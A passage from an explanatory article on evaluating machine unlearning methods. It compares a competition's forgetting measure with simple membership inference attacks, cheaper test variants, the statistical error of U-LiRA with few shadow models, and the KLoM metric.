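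All the entries shared the 512 retrained models, so each new entry needed only 512 unlearning runs. The organisers allowed eight hours for these, or 56 seconds per run, and limited each run to roughly a fifth of the time retraining takes. One entry could therefore use as much computing as about 100 retrainings. All 1,923 submissions together would need nearly a million unlearning runs.

### The simple attack on the competition entries

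After the competition, the organisers compared their measure of forgetting with the Basic MIA. They ran the Basic MIA on 500 unlearned models for each method and on 500 retrained models, and measured how far apart its accuracies on the two sets were. The leading entries beat plain fine-tuning on both measures, but their order differed. An entry called Sebastian, which resets 99% of the weights and then trains on the retain set, was far ahead on the organisers' measure but did not stand out in the same way under the Basic MIA.

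The organisers do not draw a firm conclusion because the simple attack's confidence intervals were very wide, which is itself a weakness of the attack. If 500 models per method are not enough to determine the order of the leading entries, a paper that compares similar methods over three or ten runs would probably get the order right only by luck.

*Deep Unlearn* tested a method with the same design as Sebastian, called PRMQ. Against the simple attack, PRMQ tied with fine-tuning, with each in the best group six times and the average group three times. In the competition analysis, Sebastian had the best forgetting score and the fine-tuning baseline had the worst. Some of this difference may come from the fine-tuning itself rather than the attacks, because *Deep Unlearn* tuned it carefully, while the competition organisers' baseline was a single pass over the retain set.

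The difference in forget-set accuracy between unlearned and retrained models takes even less compute to measure, but it did not reproduce the ranking either. Several methods with similar accuracy differences had very different forgetting scores.

### Cheaper versions of the competition's test

The organisers also looked for ways to make their own test cheaper without changing the order. For their analysis they used 1,024 models per group instead of 512, and repeated the measurement 20 times to obtain confidence intervals. The most rigorous version trains new models for every repetition. The cheaper ones reuse some of them. These are the totals for testing one method:

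| Version | Original models | Retrained models | Unlearning runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models for every repetition | 20,480 | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Random draws from a shared pool | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Same original and retrained models each time | 1,024 | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| One original model, same retrained models each time | 1 | 1,024 | 20,480 |

The first three versions gave similar scores and ranked the methods in the same order. Reusing the original and retrained models cuts the number of trainings from 40,960 to 2,048, so most of the extra training in the rigorous version did not change the ranking.

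The competition used the last version, which underrated an entry called Fanchuan. The organisers attribute this to Fanchuan adding no random noise. If it always starts from the same original model, its 512 or 1,024 results are probably too similar to cover the range of retrained models, which makes it easier for a rule to tell the two groups apart. The competition's scoring therefore favoured methods that add randomness.

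These results show that a strong test can use much less computation and still rank the unlearning methods in the same order. They don't support replacing it with a simple attack, because every version of the strong test still evaluates each photograph separately against about a thousand retrained models.

Even the less compute-intensive versions take a lot of computing when a developer uses them to choose settings. To compare older methods fairly with the entries, the organisers tried up to 27 combinations of settings for most older methods, with ten repetitions of 512 runs each, which comes to as many as 138,000 unlearning runs for one method. They concede that this is not always practical. The entrants had an advantage because they had developed their methods to raise this particular score, although the organisers kept the attacks secret to discourage them from tailoring entries to the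 test.

The ranking also depends on the data. When the organisers switched to a dataset of handwritten characters and adjusted the settings only lightly, they found that some of the leading entries no longer beat the older methods, and they could not find good settings for Fanchuan. A published ranking may therefore not hold on a developer's own data, whichever attack produced it.

### U-LiRA with fewer models

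Other researchers have made U-LiRA cheaper by training fewer models, which makes its curves less reliable. What matters most is how many separate training runs lie behind the forgotten scores for one picture. With n independent runs, the typical error in a standard deviation is about

1 / √(2(n − 1))

The table applies this to four published versions. It assumes that half of the models in the first three serve as shadow models, and that each *Deep Unlearn* model trained on half of the pictures and forgot a tenth of that half at a time.

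| Evaluation | Models trained before unlearning | Training runs behind one picture's forgotten scores | Typical error in the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes and colleagues | 256 | about 64 | 9% |
| *Attribute-to-Delete* | 50 | about 12 | 21% |
| *Deep Unlearn* | 64 | about 10 | 24% |
| *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* | 3 | 3 | 50% |

With three scores, the estimated standard deviation is between 0.23 and 1.73 times the true one 90% of the time.

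In the LiRA example, the picture scores 2 on average after unlearning and 1 if the model never saw it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. Suppose three unlearned models score 1.85, 2.00 and 2.15, and three that never saw the picture score 0.4, 1.0 and 1.6. The estimated averages are exactly right, but the estimated standard deviations are 0.15 and 0.6. If a target model then scores 1.6, the true curves make that score about 1.5 times as likely for an unlearned model as for one that never saw the picture. The fitted curves make it more than 5 times as likely for a model that never saw the picture, because the fitted unlearned curve is too narrow. About one picture in 12 would have an unlearned curve at least this narrow by chance. In practice the estimated averages would usually be wrong too, typically by more than half of the true standard deviation.

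*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* avoids such fits by pooling the scores of each class, at the cost of the separate test for each picture.

Using fewer shadow models tends to make an unlearning method look safer, because the attack's curves are estimated less accurately and this generally weakens it on new models. If one paper reports a U-LiRA accuracy of 55% with three shadow models and another reports 60% with 256, the second paper's method may well leak less. The choice of targets can matter even more, as it did when Naderloui and colleagues tested SCRUB.

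Even at full strength, U-LiRA would give the top rank to a method that ruins the model, so *Attribute-to-Delete* relies mainly on another measure, KLoM, and uses U-LiRA as a further check. For each example, KLoM measures the distance between the output distributions of unlearned and retrained models. It is 0 for perfect unlearning, and a model that answers at random would score badly because retrained models don't answer at random. The paper reports the 95th percentile of these distances as well as the average, because the average can be good even when unlearning fails badly on some examples. KLoM still requires many unlearned and retrained models to estimate the two distributions.
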